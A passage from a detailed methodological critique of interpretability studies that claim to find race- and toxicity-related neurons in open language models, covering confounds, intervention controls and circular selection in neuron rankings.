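The comparison also relies on activation levels across different neurons, which have no common scale. Because Llama misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, Hu and colleagues single out its Asian indirect neurons, whose activations average between 0.27 and 0.47. But the White direct set, a single neuron that promotes "White", has a higher average in five of the eight outcomes that occurred, which by the same reasoning should bias Llama toward answering "White" instead.

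Several of the averages rest on very few sentences. The three models produced 12 kinds of mistake between them, and 7 of those occurred four times or fewer:

| Model | Actual race and answer | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White, answered Black | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Black, answered White | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Asian, answered White | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | White, answered Asian | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | Asian, answered White | 1 |
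| Llama-3.1-8B | Asian, answered White | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Asian, answered Black | 2 |

Qwen's Black indirect neurons have their highest average activation, 5.80, on the four sentences about Black patients whom the model classified as White. If this result holds up, the neurons were most active when the model gave the wrong answer. But if activations vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 3, an average of four has a standard error of 1.5, and 5.80 isn't clearly different from the average of 3.30 for correctly classified Black patients.

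Sorting by the model's answer causes another problem, because the correctly classified patients aren't a random sample of their group. Llama classified only about a quarter of the White patients correctly, presumably those with the clearest cues. A fairer comparison uses every patient in a group. For Llama's Black direct neurons, this makes little difference. Weighting the averages by the number of sentences gives about −1.17 for all White patients, still well above both averages for Black patients (−1.97 and −1.66).

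### One neuron at a time

A set's average activation can hide large differences between its neurons. Qwen's Asian direct set has seven neurons, so its average of 6.04 could come from one neuron at about 42 and six at zero. One of the seven, neuron 16570, mostly promotes words for habits, and another promotes nationalities in general. If either activates strongly for reasons unrelated to the group, it could account for most of the average, and the neurons that do promote "Asian" would contribute little to it.

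A low average across a set of neurons can also hide one that is selective. Llama's three Asian neurons on ToxiGen promote, respectively, words for China, Chinese surnames and the compass direction "east". Toxic statements about Asian people probably mention China fairly often and surnames hardly ever. If the China neuron averaged 0.45 on these statements and the other two −0.15 each, the set would average 0.05, which is the published figure.

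Mistral's Asian set has only one neuron, so averaging across neurons can't explain its poor result. The neuron's top tokens are "Japanese" and "Korean", along with fragments like "Kol" and "Kaz", whereas ToxiGen's Asian category combines statements labeled "asian" and "chinese". The neuron may respond well to texts about Japan and Korea, but ToxiGen would hardly test that.

Researchers should report a standardized difference or an AUC for each neuron, with a confidence interval. For clinical notes, the interval has to account for several sentences coming from one patient, because ten sentences about the same Russian-speaking man are closer to one observation than to ten. A common solution is to draw patients at random with replacement, recompute the AUC from all their sentences, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the result varies. Researchers should also compute these statistics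 on texts that were not used to choose the neurons.

### Topic and toxicity

Even a precise difference in activation between groups may come from the stereotypes in ToxiGen, which differ from group to group, rather than from the groups themselves. The probe directions show signs of these stereotypes. Llama's direction for Middle Eastern people has "ISIL" among its top tokens, and Mistral's direction for Native Americans has "medicine". A neuron that responds to terrorism or traditional medicine would be more active on statements about one group than on statements about the others, and it would lie on the diagonal of the heatmap just as a neuron that responds to the group itself would.

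The off-diagonal values can hint at such shared topics. Qwen's Latino neurons average 0.71 on statements about Latinos and 0.46 on statements about Native Americans, but at most 0.18 on any other group. These neurons promote words like "Spanish", "Brazil" and "Mexico", so they may be selective for something broader than Latinos, such as the Americas or their history.

In clinical notes, a neuron that seems to track a patient's race may be responding to the topic. Qwen's direct-cue direction for Black patients has the Chinese character for malaria (疟) among its top tokens. One of the two indirect-cue neurons for Black patients promotes "Kenya", "Ghana" and "Nigeria", and may respond to any mention of Africa. Testing it on a sentence about a White patient who caught malaria on a trip to Kenya would help show whether it does.

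Toxicity is a separate confound. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on openly hostile statements and 0 on milder ones, regardless of whom they are about. If 80% of the statements about one group are hostile and 40% of those about another are, the neuron averages 0.8 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. The difference looks like selectivity for a group, but it would vanish if we compared hostile statements only with other hostile statements. Lee and colleagues found many neurons in GPT-2 that promote toxic words, so these models probably have such neurons too. To control for toxicity, researchers could score every statement for it and compare groups only among statements with similar scores.

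Dividing the texts this way works for confounds that the researcher has thought of and can measure. Controlling for topic, toxicity, length, age and gender together will leave only a few texts in some subsets.

### Matched texts

A better way to remove confounds is to compare texts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, one can change "AA" in the sentence "Pt is 42 yo AA female" to "white" or "Asian" and record each neuron's activation on every version. The topic, age, gender and writing style stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in activation.

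Matching also makes the comparison much more precise, because the researcher can subtract the two activations within each pair. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between notes with a standard deviation of 2.5, and changing "white" to "AA" raises it by 0.5 on average, with the increase varying between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 separate notes per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.71, which is larger than the difference itself. With 25 matched pairs, the standard error falls to 0.04, and the difference is more than 12 times as large. Some searches also use matched pairs to find the neurons, as *Fairness Pruning* does with contrastive prompts.

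Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, used a related design to study how five open models rate texts for qualities like toxicity and politeness. They gave each model the same text with two prompts, one asking for a rating and the other asking how a person with certain demographic attributes would rate the text. For each prompt, they selected the ten neurons in every layer with the highest activations while the model was writing its answer. They then calculated what percentage of the neurons selected with the demographic prompt were not selected without it.

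A larger share did not generally mean that the model's ratings agreed better with those of human annotators. The two were correlated only for attributes whose subgroups, such as men and women, tended to associate the same words with a given rating. Of the five models, the DeepSeek model activated the most additional neurons, but demographic prompts were least effective at steering it. Many neurons can therefore respond to a demographic cue without making the model better at representing the group's views.

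The design needs some changes to test for demographic neurons. It compares a persona with no persona, so some of the additional neurons may respond to any persona. Comparing "a Black person" with "a White person" would avoid this. Taking the ten highest activations in a layer also compares neurons without adjusting for their different scales, and it ignores strongly negative activations. Finally, Kamruzzaman and colleagues recorded the output of the activation function. In a gated model, this leaves out the multiplication by the up projection, which usually determines the activation's sign.

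Because matched texts differ only in the changed word, a neuron that appears to track a demographic group may be responding to the word itself. A neuron that responds to the letters "AA" will pass a test that always uses "AA", even if it is just as active on "AA batteries". Using several wordings helps, such as "Black", "African American" and "born in Ghana".

Some texts also stop making sense when the group changes. The ToxiGen statement about Asians and karate becomes odd if it is about Mexicans, and a neuron may respond to the oddness. Texts that people wrote about each group don't have this problem, but their topics again differ between groups. A neuron would be most convincing if it separated the groups in both kinds of text, by a margin that is large compared with the variation in its activation.

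## Changing the selected neurons' activations

A neuron can respond selectively to text about a group without affecting the model's answers, so researchers also test what happens when they change its activation. The result depends heavily on the size of the change. This is easiest to see in the work on toxicity.

### Removing toxic neurons and pushing against them

Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 medium continue 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They subtracted their probe direction in one run and, in another, a multiple of the output vector that aligned best with it, which belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19. Subtracting the output vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. After "You are such a piece of", for example, the most likely next word changed from a swear word to "work", and the swear word dropped to second place. Fine-tuning with direct preference optimization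 (DPO) lowered the score to 0.208, so subtracting one vector achieved about 60% of DPO's reduction.

Lee and colleagues chose the size of the subtraction to raise the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) about as much as DPO did, from 21.7 to 23.3. They didn't base it on neuron 770's normal activity, and they subtracted the same amount whether or not the neuron was active. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 writes less toxic text when its residual stream moves away from this direction, but not how much of the original toxicity came from the neuron.

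Measuring that requires removing what the neuron adds. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, the first version of *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, set the activations of the best-aligned neurons to zero, which researchers call ablation. They used the same model and the same prompts, so the scores are comparable:

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
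|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Subtract neuron 770's output vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Zero the 100 best-aligned neurons | 0.403 | 21.99 |
| Zero the 1,000 best-aligned neurons | 0.436 | 27.34 |
| Zero the 100 best-aligned neurons with positive activations | 0.384 | 21.78 |
| Zero the 1,000 best-aligned neurons with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.04 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Removing the entire output of 100 neurons, including neuron 770, lowered the score by 0.05, a third of the reduction Lee and colleagues achieved by steering against neuron 770's direction alone.

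Zeroing 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity even less than zeroing 100. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sign of the activations. Many of GPT-2's toxicity-aligned neurons have small negative activations, so they subtract a little toxicity from the residual stream, and zeroing them removes that effect. Ablation worked better when it spared these neurons, but toxicity stopped falling at about 0.32 (0.319 with 2,000 positively activated neurons zeroed), and by then the model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

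### How much of the training goes through aligned neurons

In the revised version of the paper, Yang and colleagues measured how much of DPO's effect goes through the best-aligned neurons. They used activation patching, running the original model with those neurons' activations replaced by values from the trained model. If DPO worked entirely through those neurons, the patched model should be about as non-toxic as the trained one. Patching the 256 best-aligned neurons reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

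To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues took all the neurons whose change during training had moved the stream away from toxicity, and sorted them by alignment and activation sign:

| Output vector points | Activation | What the neuron does | What training did | Share in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | positive | adds toxicity | made it less positive | 6.9% |
| toward toxicity | negative | removes toxicity | made it more negative | 39.1% |
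| away from toxicity | positive | removes toxicity | made it more positive | 3.2% |
| away from toxicity | negative | adds toxicity | brought it closer to zero | 50.9% |

In GPT-2, 90% of the selected neurons have negative activations, because the activation function (GELU) turns negative inputs into small negative outputs and the model has no gates.

Patching all four groups at once came close to the effect of DPO or exceeded it:

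| Model | Before training | After DPO | Four groups patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 129% |

(GPT-2 starts at 0.545 here and at 0.453 in the first version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The revision also gives two different scores for Mistral after DPO, and the table uses the one from its appendix.)

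The share can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. Nearly half of all neurons wrote more toxicity after training, and patching only those raised GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.853. In the first version of the paper, the helpful changes in GPT-2 moved the stream 48.0 units away from toxicity along the probe direction, and the others moved it back by 40.8, for a net change of 7.2. The toxicity-aligned neurons with positive activations, which Lee and colleagues had taken to be the whole explanation, supplied about 15.3 units. This is 31.8% of the helpful change but about twice the net change, so the same group can seem minor or more than sufficient depending on the total used.

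The groups also had a larger effect together than separately. Patching them one at a time in the first version lowered GPT-2's score by 0.118, 0.040, 0.043 and −0.002, a total of 0.199, while patching them together lowered it by 0.339. One possible reason is that a swear word stays the most likely next word until the push against it is large enough. If so, testing a small set of neurons alone will understate their effect when many others change too.

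### What patching shows about where a concept is

Patching measures only the effect of what DPO changed, so the 3.1% in Llama doesn't rule out that the aligned neurons represent toxicity. If DPO leaves a neuron's activation unchanged, patching that neuron does nothing, even if the neuron causes most of the model's swearing. DPO also didn't selectively change the aligned neurons. The correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation was at most 0.004 in all four models.

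The 256 neurons make up only 0.06% of Llama's neurons but account for 3.1% of DPO's effect. Selecting neurons by cosine similarity to the probe direction therefore does pick out ones that matter more than most, but they are too few to account for much of the effect.

The success of patching the four groups is also limited evidence. They include more than half of the model's neurons, and Yang and colleagues chose them because their changes had moved the residual stream away from toxicity, so patching them was bound to move it the same way. The result confirms that moving the stream along the probe direction lowers toxicity, but it doesn't show that each of Llama's 239,460 selected neurons has anything to do with toxicity, because nearly every vector has a slight positive or negative cosine with any given direction.

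In one experiment, Yang and colleagues changed between 1% and about half of all neurons without using any values from the trained model. They raised or lowered each activation depending on its sign and the neuron's alignment. Changing 55% of the neurons lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.241, the same score as after DPO. The text also became somewhat worse, as the overlap between Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

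Choosing the 55% by cosine similarity worked better than choosing the neurons with the smallest activations in the three larger models (0.125 compared with 0.229 in Mistral), but worse in GPT-2 (0.203 compared with 0.111). Under both rules, a neuron's alignment still determined whether its activation went up or down. When a change covers half the model, the sign of the cosine seems to matter more than the ranking.

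They also got comparable results when they replaced the probe with a direction that needs no labeled texts. This direction was the average embedding of five swear words and insults minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". A search for demographic neurons could include a similar check by ranking neurons by their cosine similarity to the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Asian" and "White". If this produced the same list as the probe, the probe would have found little beyond the words themselves.

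### Changing the race neurons

Hu and colleagues changed far fewer neurons, between one and seven at a time, but changed each one much more. They used the same task as in their activation measurements, in which the model infers a patient's race from indirect cues. Before they changed any neurons, Llama made 413 mistakes, and in 395 of them it classified a White patient as Asian.

The model may make this mistake because it tends to pick the last option, which is always "Asian" in the prompt, rather than because of anything it has learned about race. Running the task with the options in a different order would show how much of the error depends on position.

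Hu and colleagues then altered the neurons they had selected for the group that the model wrongly named. These were the Asian neurons in Qwen and Llama and the Black neurons in Mistral, a choice based on the errors themselves. They multiplied positive activations by a negative factor and negative activations by a positive one, so that the new activation was always negative:

new a_j = −f × |a_j|, with f = 5, 10 or 20

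At a factor of 5, an activation of 2 becomes −10, and so does an activation of −2. The results below are for the neurons found with the direct-cue probe:

| Model | All mistakes | Most common mistake | Corrected at factor 5 | At higher factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | White answered Asian, 27 | 100% | 63% unusable answers at 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | White answered Black, 16 | 75% | more answers of "Asian" |
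| Llama-3.1-8B | 413 | White answered Asian, 395 | about 80% | similar at 10, some unusable answers at 20 |

Changing the direct-cue neurons eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models at every factor. Changing the indirect-cue neurons corrected the answers for fewer patients and left some of the original wrong answers in place. Hu and colleagues conclude that the direct-cue neurons have the stronger causal influence, and they recommend a factor of 5.

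### Why a flip by five is not an ablation

Ablation shows what the model does without a neuron's contribution. Hu and colleagues' rule makes the neuron push against its own output vector, five times as hard as it was pushing before. The difference is large even for one neuron. Take again a token whose unembedding vector has a dot product of 0.5 with v_j. Before rescaling, the two changes multiply the token's probability by these factors:

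| Activation before | Zeroed | Flipped by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.0025 |
| −2 | 2.7 | 0.018 |

For the positive activation, both changes make the token less likely, but the flip's effect is about 150 times stronger. For the negative activation, the neuron was suppressing the token, so zeroing the neuron makes the token more likely, while the flip makes it even less likely.

The second row matters for Llama because its Asian direct neurons had an average activation of −0.59 when it classified White patients as Asian. On average, they were already pushing the stream away from "Asian". The paper reports only the average, so one of the three neurons could still have been positive, but as a set they don't appear to have caused the mistake. The intervention probably worked by strengthening this existing push, and zeroing the neurons might have produced slightly more mistakes.

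Qwen's Asian direct neurons are more likely to be a cause, because they averaged 5.85 on the misclassified patients. The flip moved that average to about −29. Without intervention, no average that Hu and colleagues report for any set in any model is below −5, so this value is probably far outside what the rest of the model normally receives. In their work on toxicity, Yang and colleagues warn that when an unrealistic change to a component produces a behavior, this doesn't show that the component alone is responsible for it.

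Very large changes also weaken everything else in the stream, because the final normalization divides the whole stream by its size. If the stream has length 100 and the intervention adds a vector of length 200 at right angles to it, the new length is 224, and normalization shrinks the original contents to 45% of their former weight. This may be why 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable at a factor of 20.

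Of the unusable answers that Hu and colleagues print, two begin with "Russian", presumably the patient's language, and two with "Yellow", an old and offensive term for Asian people. If "Yellow" has that meaning here, the flip blocked the word "Asian" without changing the model's conclusion about the patient. Hu and colleagues say that their intervention changed how the models used racial knowledge but did not erase it.

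### Why the direct neurons had more effect

The comparison between direct and indirect neurons looks like a test of two kinds of neurons, but the two interventions also differed in size. The change to each activation is −6a_j if a_j was positive and −4|a_j| if it was negative. If every neuron in a set had the set's average activation on the misclassified patients, the totals would be:

| Set | Neurons | Average activation | Total change at factor 5 |
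|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Asian direct | 7 | 5.85 | −246 |
| Qwen, Asian indirect | 7 | −0.96 | −27 |
| Mistral, Black direct | 5 | 0.89 | −27 |
| Mistral, Black indirect | 1 | −0.42 | −1.7 |
| Llama, Asian direct | 3 | −0.59 | −7.1 |
| Llama, Asian indirect | 3 | 0.33 | −5.9 |

These totals are only a rough guide, because each neuron has its own scale and output vector length, and positive and negative activations cancel in an average. Still, the direct intervention was about nine times as large as the indirect one in Qwen and 16 times as large in Mistral. Mistral's single indirect neuron is also one of its five direct neurons, so the direct intervention included the whole indirect intervention plus four more neurons, and a larger effect was to be expected.

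The two changes were similar in size only in Llama. Hu and colleagues found it notable that Llama's indirect neurons had less effect than the direct neurons despite being more active. But the indirect neurons were more active only when the sign is counted; the direct neurons had a larger average absolute activation (0.59 compared with 0.33), and the size of the flip depends on the absolute value.

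Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the direct neurons help to produce the racial labels, while an indirect cue such as a language can lead to the answer by several routes, so other parts of the network compensate for the change. The tokens that the neurons promote fit the first half of this explanation well. The two sets in Llama share a neuron for China. The other two direct neurons promote Chinese surnames and words like "Asia" and "Asian", whereas the other two indirect neurons promote words like "Indian", "Hindi" and "Mumbai". Since "Asian", unlike "Mumbai", is one of the three permitted answers, the direct neurons may have had more effect because they promote the answer itself, whether or not they help work out the patient's race. The experiment doesn't test whether other parts of the network compensate.

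### Whether any push toward "White" would do

The scores cover only White patients whom the model had misclassified. A model that answered "White" to everything would therefore get 100%, and any intervention that made "White" more likely regardless of the sentence could also raise the score.

The intervention could have produced these results without favoring "White". Suppressing the wrong answer leaves two of the three options, and choosing between them at random would be right half the time. Mistral's 75% is 12 of 16 patients, and random choice would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Random choice can't explain Llama's 80% of 395 patients, but suppressing the wrong answer could if Llama already ranked "White" second for most of them. That is likely when the cue is that the patient speaks Russian. Llama's probabilities for the three options before the intervention would show whether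 it ranked them this way.

Hu and colleagues don't report what happened to Asian or Black patients whom the models had classified correctly. If the Asian neurons had caused a specific error, changing them should correct the misclassified White patients without affecting the Asian patients. The paper's activation averages give some idea of the likely effect. Llama's Asian direct neurons averaged −0.55 on correctly classified Asian patients and −0.59 on misclassified White patients, so the flip would push against "Asian" almost equally hard in both groups. In Qwen, the averages were 3.86 and 5.85, so the push would be about two thirds as strong on the Asian patients as on the White patients.

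Whether Asian patients would lose their correct label depends on how far the logit for "Asian" exceeds the logit for "White". Suppose this gap is 1 for the misclassified White patients and 4 for the Asian patients. An intervention that lowers the gap by 2 corrects every misclassified White patient's label and leaves the Asian patients' labels unchanged. One that lowers it by 5 makes the same corrections but also changes every Asian patient's label to "White". Both would score 100% in Hu and colleagues' test. The first would be a real improvement, especially in Llama, which answers "Asian" far too often.

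### Controls for an intervention

The first control is to run the intervention on every patient and report the answers before and after, grouped by the patients' actual race. In the second, the researcher leaves the neurons unchanged and subtracts a constant from the logit for "Asian", choosing the constant that corrects the answers for as many White patients as the flip does. If the flip preserves no more of the Asian patients' correct answers than subtracting the constant does, then the neurons' response to the text gives the flip no advantage.

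Hu and colleagues also don't report changing random neurons, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the late layers in any way. Such a control should use the same number of neurons from the same layers and several random draws. It also has to match the size of the disturbance, because a random neuron may have a much smaller activation than those in Qwen's Asian set. The intervention moves the stream by

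δ = Σ (new a_j − a_j) × v_j

where j runs over the altered neurons. If δ has length 30 for the selected neurons and length 3 for the random ones, the comparison is mostly between a large change and a small one. The researcher can scale up the changes to the random neurons until the lengths match. Hu and colleagues report no control matched in this way either.

A random shift of the same length is still a fairly easy comparison to beat. In thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Asian" and "White", so it will hardly affect the choice between them. A harder comparison uses neurons that promote "Asian" but did not rank high in cosine similarity to the probe. If changing these works just as well, the neurons could have been chosen by the tokens they promote, without the probe.

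Researchers can also vary the strength of the change. Setting the neurons to zero, as *Fairness Pruning* does, would show what the model does without them. For neurons with positive activations, a factor of 1 reverses the contribution without enlarging it. If Qwen's mistakes disappeared when the seven neurons were set to zero, that would be much better evidence than the result at a factor of 5 that these neurons had caused the mistakes. Researchers should also measure text quality at each strength. Both toxicity studies report perplexity, while Hu and colleagues count only unusable answers.

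Replacing activations with values the model produces on real text is safer still. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues replaced the activations of more than half of GPT-2's neurons with averages from the trained model, and perplexity rose only from 21.70 to 21.76. Zeroing just 1,000 neurons had raised it to 27.34. For race, the values could come from a matched sentence. A researcher could record the Asian neurons' activations while the model reads "Pt required a Mandarin interpreter" and insert them while it reads "Pt required a Russian interpreter". If the answer changes from "White" to "Asian", the neurons carry information about the patient that the model uses, at activation levels that occur in practice. The reverse swap tests whether the model still answers "Asian" for the Mandarin speaker when these neurons have their values from the Russian sentence.

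## Selecting and testing neurons on the same data

Hu and colleagues chose which neurons to flip by counting each model's mistakes, then measured the flip's success on those same mistakes. This is a form of circular selection, which means using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it. Noise partly determines which neurons look best, so the chosen neurons tend to look better on those data than they really are.

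### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call the problem double dipping. A functional MRI scan typically measures activity in about 100,000 small cubes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers often analyze only the few that seem to respond to whatever they are studying. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 functional MRI studies that five prestigious journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one result came from voxels the researchers had selected using the same data. Another 20 didn't describe their methods well enough to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all these studies are wrong, because the distortion can be small, and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

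The distortion can also be large enough to produce high accuracy from random numbers. In one experiment, people viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used data from all the runs to select the voxels in one brain region that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the kind of object with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

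The training and test runs were separate, but the voxels were selected using data from both. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object. The original selection had therefore exaggerated a real result for the kind of object and produced an entirely false one for the task. Selecting and testing neurons on the same data can cause the same error, even if the probe has a proper test set.

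Strict selection doesn't solve the problem. In a simulated scan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made one region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to compare A with B. A false difference between A and B should have appeared in 5 of 100 simulations, but it appeared in 20. The search had found the right region, but at the region's edges it was more likely to select voxels in which noise had raised the response to A.

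A better-known warning about a related mistake comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some voxels seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this study and also cites Vul and colleagues, who showed in 2009 that non-independent analyses had produced falsely large correlations between brain activity and behavior. Correcting for multiple tests shows whether the best of 100,000 voxels beats what chance would produce among that many, but it doesn't remove the exaggeration from that voxel's measured effect.

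### Twenty selective neurons from pure noise

Suppose that none of the 57,344 neurons in Llama's last four layers responds to a patient's group. A researcher has 50 texts about each of two groups and computes every neuron's standardized difference d. The true value is 0 for all neurons, but each estimate has a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

The 20 highest of 57,344 normal draws average about 3.65 standard errors above the mean, so the 20 best neurons have an average d of

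3.65 × 0.2 = 0.73

On new texts, the same neurons average about 0.

A d of 0.73 corresponds to an AUC of 0.70, which looks like moderate selectivity. Averaging the 20 neurons' activations, as a heatmap does, inflates the apparent selectivity further. If the neurons vary independently and on the same scale, averaging them shrinks the variation between texts by a factor of √20 but leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. The average then has a d of about 3.3 and separates the two groups almost perfectly.

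| Texts per group | Average d of the top 20 | AUC of a typical one | AUC of their average | AUC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Real activations are correlated, so the search has fewer independent chances to find a large difference, and averaging removes less noise. With real activations, the exaggeration would probably be smaller than in the table.

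Selection also inflates d when some neurons do respond to the group. Suppose 100 of the neurons have a true d of 0.4 and the researcher again has 50 texts per group. About 7 of the top 20 will respond to the group and 13 will be noise. On the texts used for selection, the 7 average 0.79, about twice their true d, and the 13 average 0.75, so the researcher can't tell them apart. On new texts, the averages fall to 0.4 and 0, which makes the difference easy to see.

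### How noise enters a ranking of weights

Hu and colleagues ranked neurons by an alignment score that uses only output vectors and the probe direction, not activations. The selection could still be circular, because the probe direction comes from texts, and each neuron's activations on those texts helped to shape it.

This is clearest if the probe direction is simply the difference of means. Apart from the contributions of attention and the embedding, that difference is a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation difference in the sample:

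difference of means = Σ (mean a_j on A − mean a_j on B) × v_j + other parts

For example, three neurons might write (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). None of them responds to the group, but in this sample their mean activations differ between the groups by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 by chance. The difference of means is then (0.3, −0.1, 0.1), and the neurons' cosines with it are 0.90, −0.30 and 0.30. Ranking the neurons by cosine therefore puts them in the same order as their chance differences. If the researcher then measures activations on the same texts, the top neuron will be more active on group A.

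In a real model, other neurons mostly drown out this effect. Llama's last four layers have 14 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so a neuron's cosine depends mainly on what thousands of others contributed in overlapping directions. If the output vectors have equal length and random directions, and the activations vary independently and equally, the correlation between a neuron's chance difference and its cosine is about

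r = 1 / √(1 + N/D)

where N is the number of neurons that write to the stream and D is the stream's dimension. For the last four layers alone, r is 1/√15, or 0.26. The 20 best-aligned neurons would then have an average d of 0.26 × 0.73 = 0.19 on the probe's own 50 texts per group, and 0 on new texts. If the neurons in all 32 layers contribute equally, r falls to 0.09 and the average d to 0.07. The ranking by weights would therefore pass on between about a tenth and a quarter of the exaggeration that comes from selecting on activations directly. Averaging over the 20 neurons magnifies it here too, giving AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.72.

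Correlated activations could make this leak larger. If the texts about Asian patients happen to mention surgery more often, the neurons that respond to surgery will all differ in activation between the groups. If these neurons also have similar output vectors, they will shift the probe in the same direction and all rise in the ranking.

Early in training, a probe behaves much like the difference of means. If the groups are the same size and the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each group's weights exactly along the difference between that group's mean state and the overall mean. Later steps can fit the sample more closely. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that in 100 dimensions, a linear boundary can always separate 100 data points, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on fewer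 texts than that can generally fit any labels, including random ones.

Such a probe makes the result circular. Its score is a sum of contributions, so if the score separates the groups in the training texts, some of those contributions must differ between the groups, and much of the difference presumably comes from the neurons. Neurons that point toward a group will then tend to be more active on that group's training texts, even if the labels are meaningless. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe weighting as a continuous form of selection, and a probe weights every dimension of the stream.

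Using more texts reduces the exaggeration. If there is no real difference between the groups, ten times as many texts cut it by a factor of about three. The reduction is roughly tenfold if real group differences already determine most of the ranking, because noise then has less influence on both the choice of neurons and their measured activations. A strong penalty on the probe's weights also helps, since it keeps the probe from fitting individual texts. But it only brings the probe closer to the sample's difference of means, which has its own sampling error that only more texts can reduce.

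### What Hu and colleagues reused

The table follows the data through each step of the search for race neurons.

| Step | What it used | Overlap with earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training the probes | Part of ToxiGen, of C-REACT's direct cues, and of its indirect cues | None |
| Ranking neurons | Output vectors and probe directions | Depends on the probe's training texts |
| Filtering by tokens | Token readings and a reader who knew the group | No texts |
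| ToxiGen heatmap | ToxiGen "test samples" | Probably none, but the same dataset |
| Activations on clinical notes | Indirect-cue sentences, sorted by the model's answer | None for the direct-cue neurons except perhaps the same patients; possibly a lot for the indirect-cue neurons |
| Choosing which group's neurons to flip | The models' mistakes on indirect-cue sentences | The sentences from the previous step |
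| Choosing the flip factor and scoring the flip | The most common mistake in each model | The same mistakes |

This problem probably has little effect on the ToxiGen heatmap. The first version of the paper says the heatmap used "test samples". If these are the texts on which Hu and colleagues tested the probe, as the phrase suggests, then no statement was used both to train the probe and to make the heatmap. The paper doesn't give the size of the split, but the three reported accuracies are only possible with a test set of at least 613 statements. Even if the heatmap included training texts, the effect would probably be small. The annotated part of ToxiGen averages about 760 statements for each of its 13 original groups, and with that many, the calculation above gives an exaggeration of at most about 0.05 standard deviations per neuron.

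The overlap is less clear for the clinical notes. The indirect-cue probe's test set probably had only 87 sentences, and the race-prediction task used 537 sentences about White patients alone, so at least 450 of those were outside the probe's test set. Hu and colleagues either trained the probe on them or left them out of its data, perhaps to balance the groups. The second explanation is plausible because the indirect-cue probes' accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly equal, as expected with balanced data. A list of the sentences used at each step would show which explanation is correct.

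Any such overlap could have inflated the indirect-cue neurons' results on these sentences. It could explain a tiny gap between groups, like the one for Llama's Black neurons, but probably not the large gap for Qwen's.

The token filter also gives some protection, because token readings don't depend on the labeled texts. If a neuron ranks high only because of sampling noise, its top tokens will usually be unrelated to the group, and the filter will remove it. A neuron whose top tokens are "Kenya", "Ghana" and "Nigeria" is unlikely to have ranked high by chance. Noise can still affect which of several such neurons make the top 20, but the selection is then among a few neurons rather than 57,344.

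The intervention is the most clearly circular step, because Hu and colleagues used the same mistakes to choose the group, compare the direct-cue and indirect-cue neurons, choose the factor and report the result. This reuse matters more when there are fewer patients. Suppose each of the three factors really corrects 60% of such mistakes and their results are independent. The best of the three would then correct about 70% on average for Mistral's 16 patients and about 62% for Llama's 395. The exaggeration is probably smaller than this, because results for the same patients are unlikely to be independent. Choosing the best factor therefore can't explain Llama's correction rate of about 80%, but it makes Mistral's 75% less certain.

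Scoring only the mistakes is a bigger problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error with biological neurons. A researcher finds no overall change in activity after some manipulation, then splits the neurons by their earlier activity and finds that the less active ones became more active. Some of those neurons were less active at first only by chance, so their activity would probably have increased anyway.

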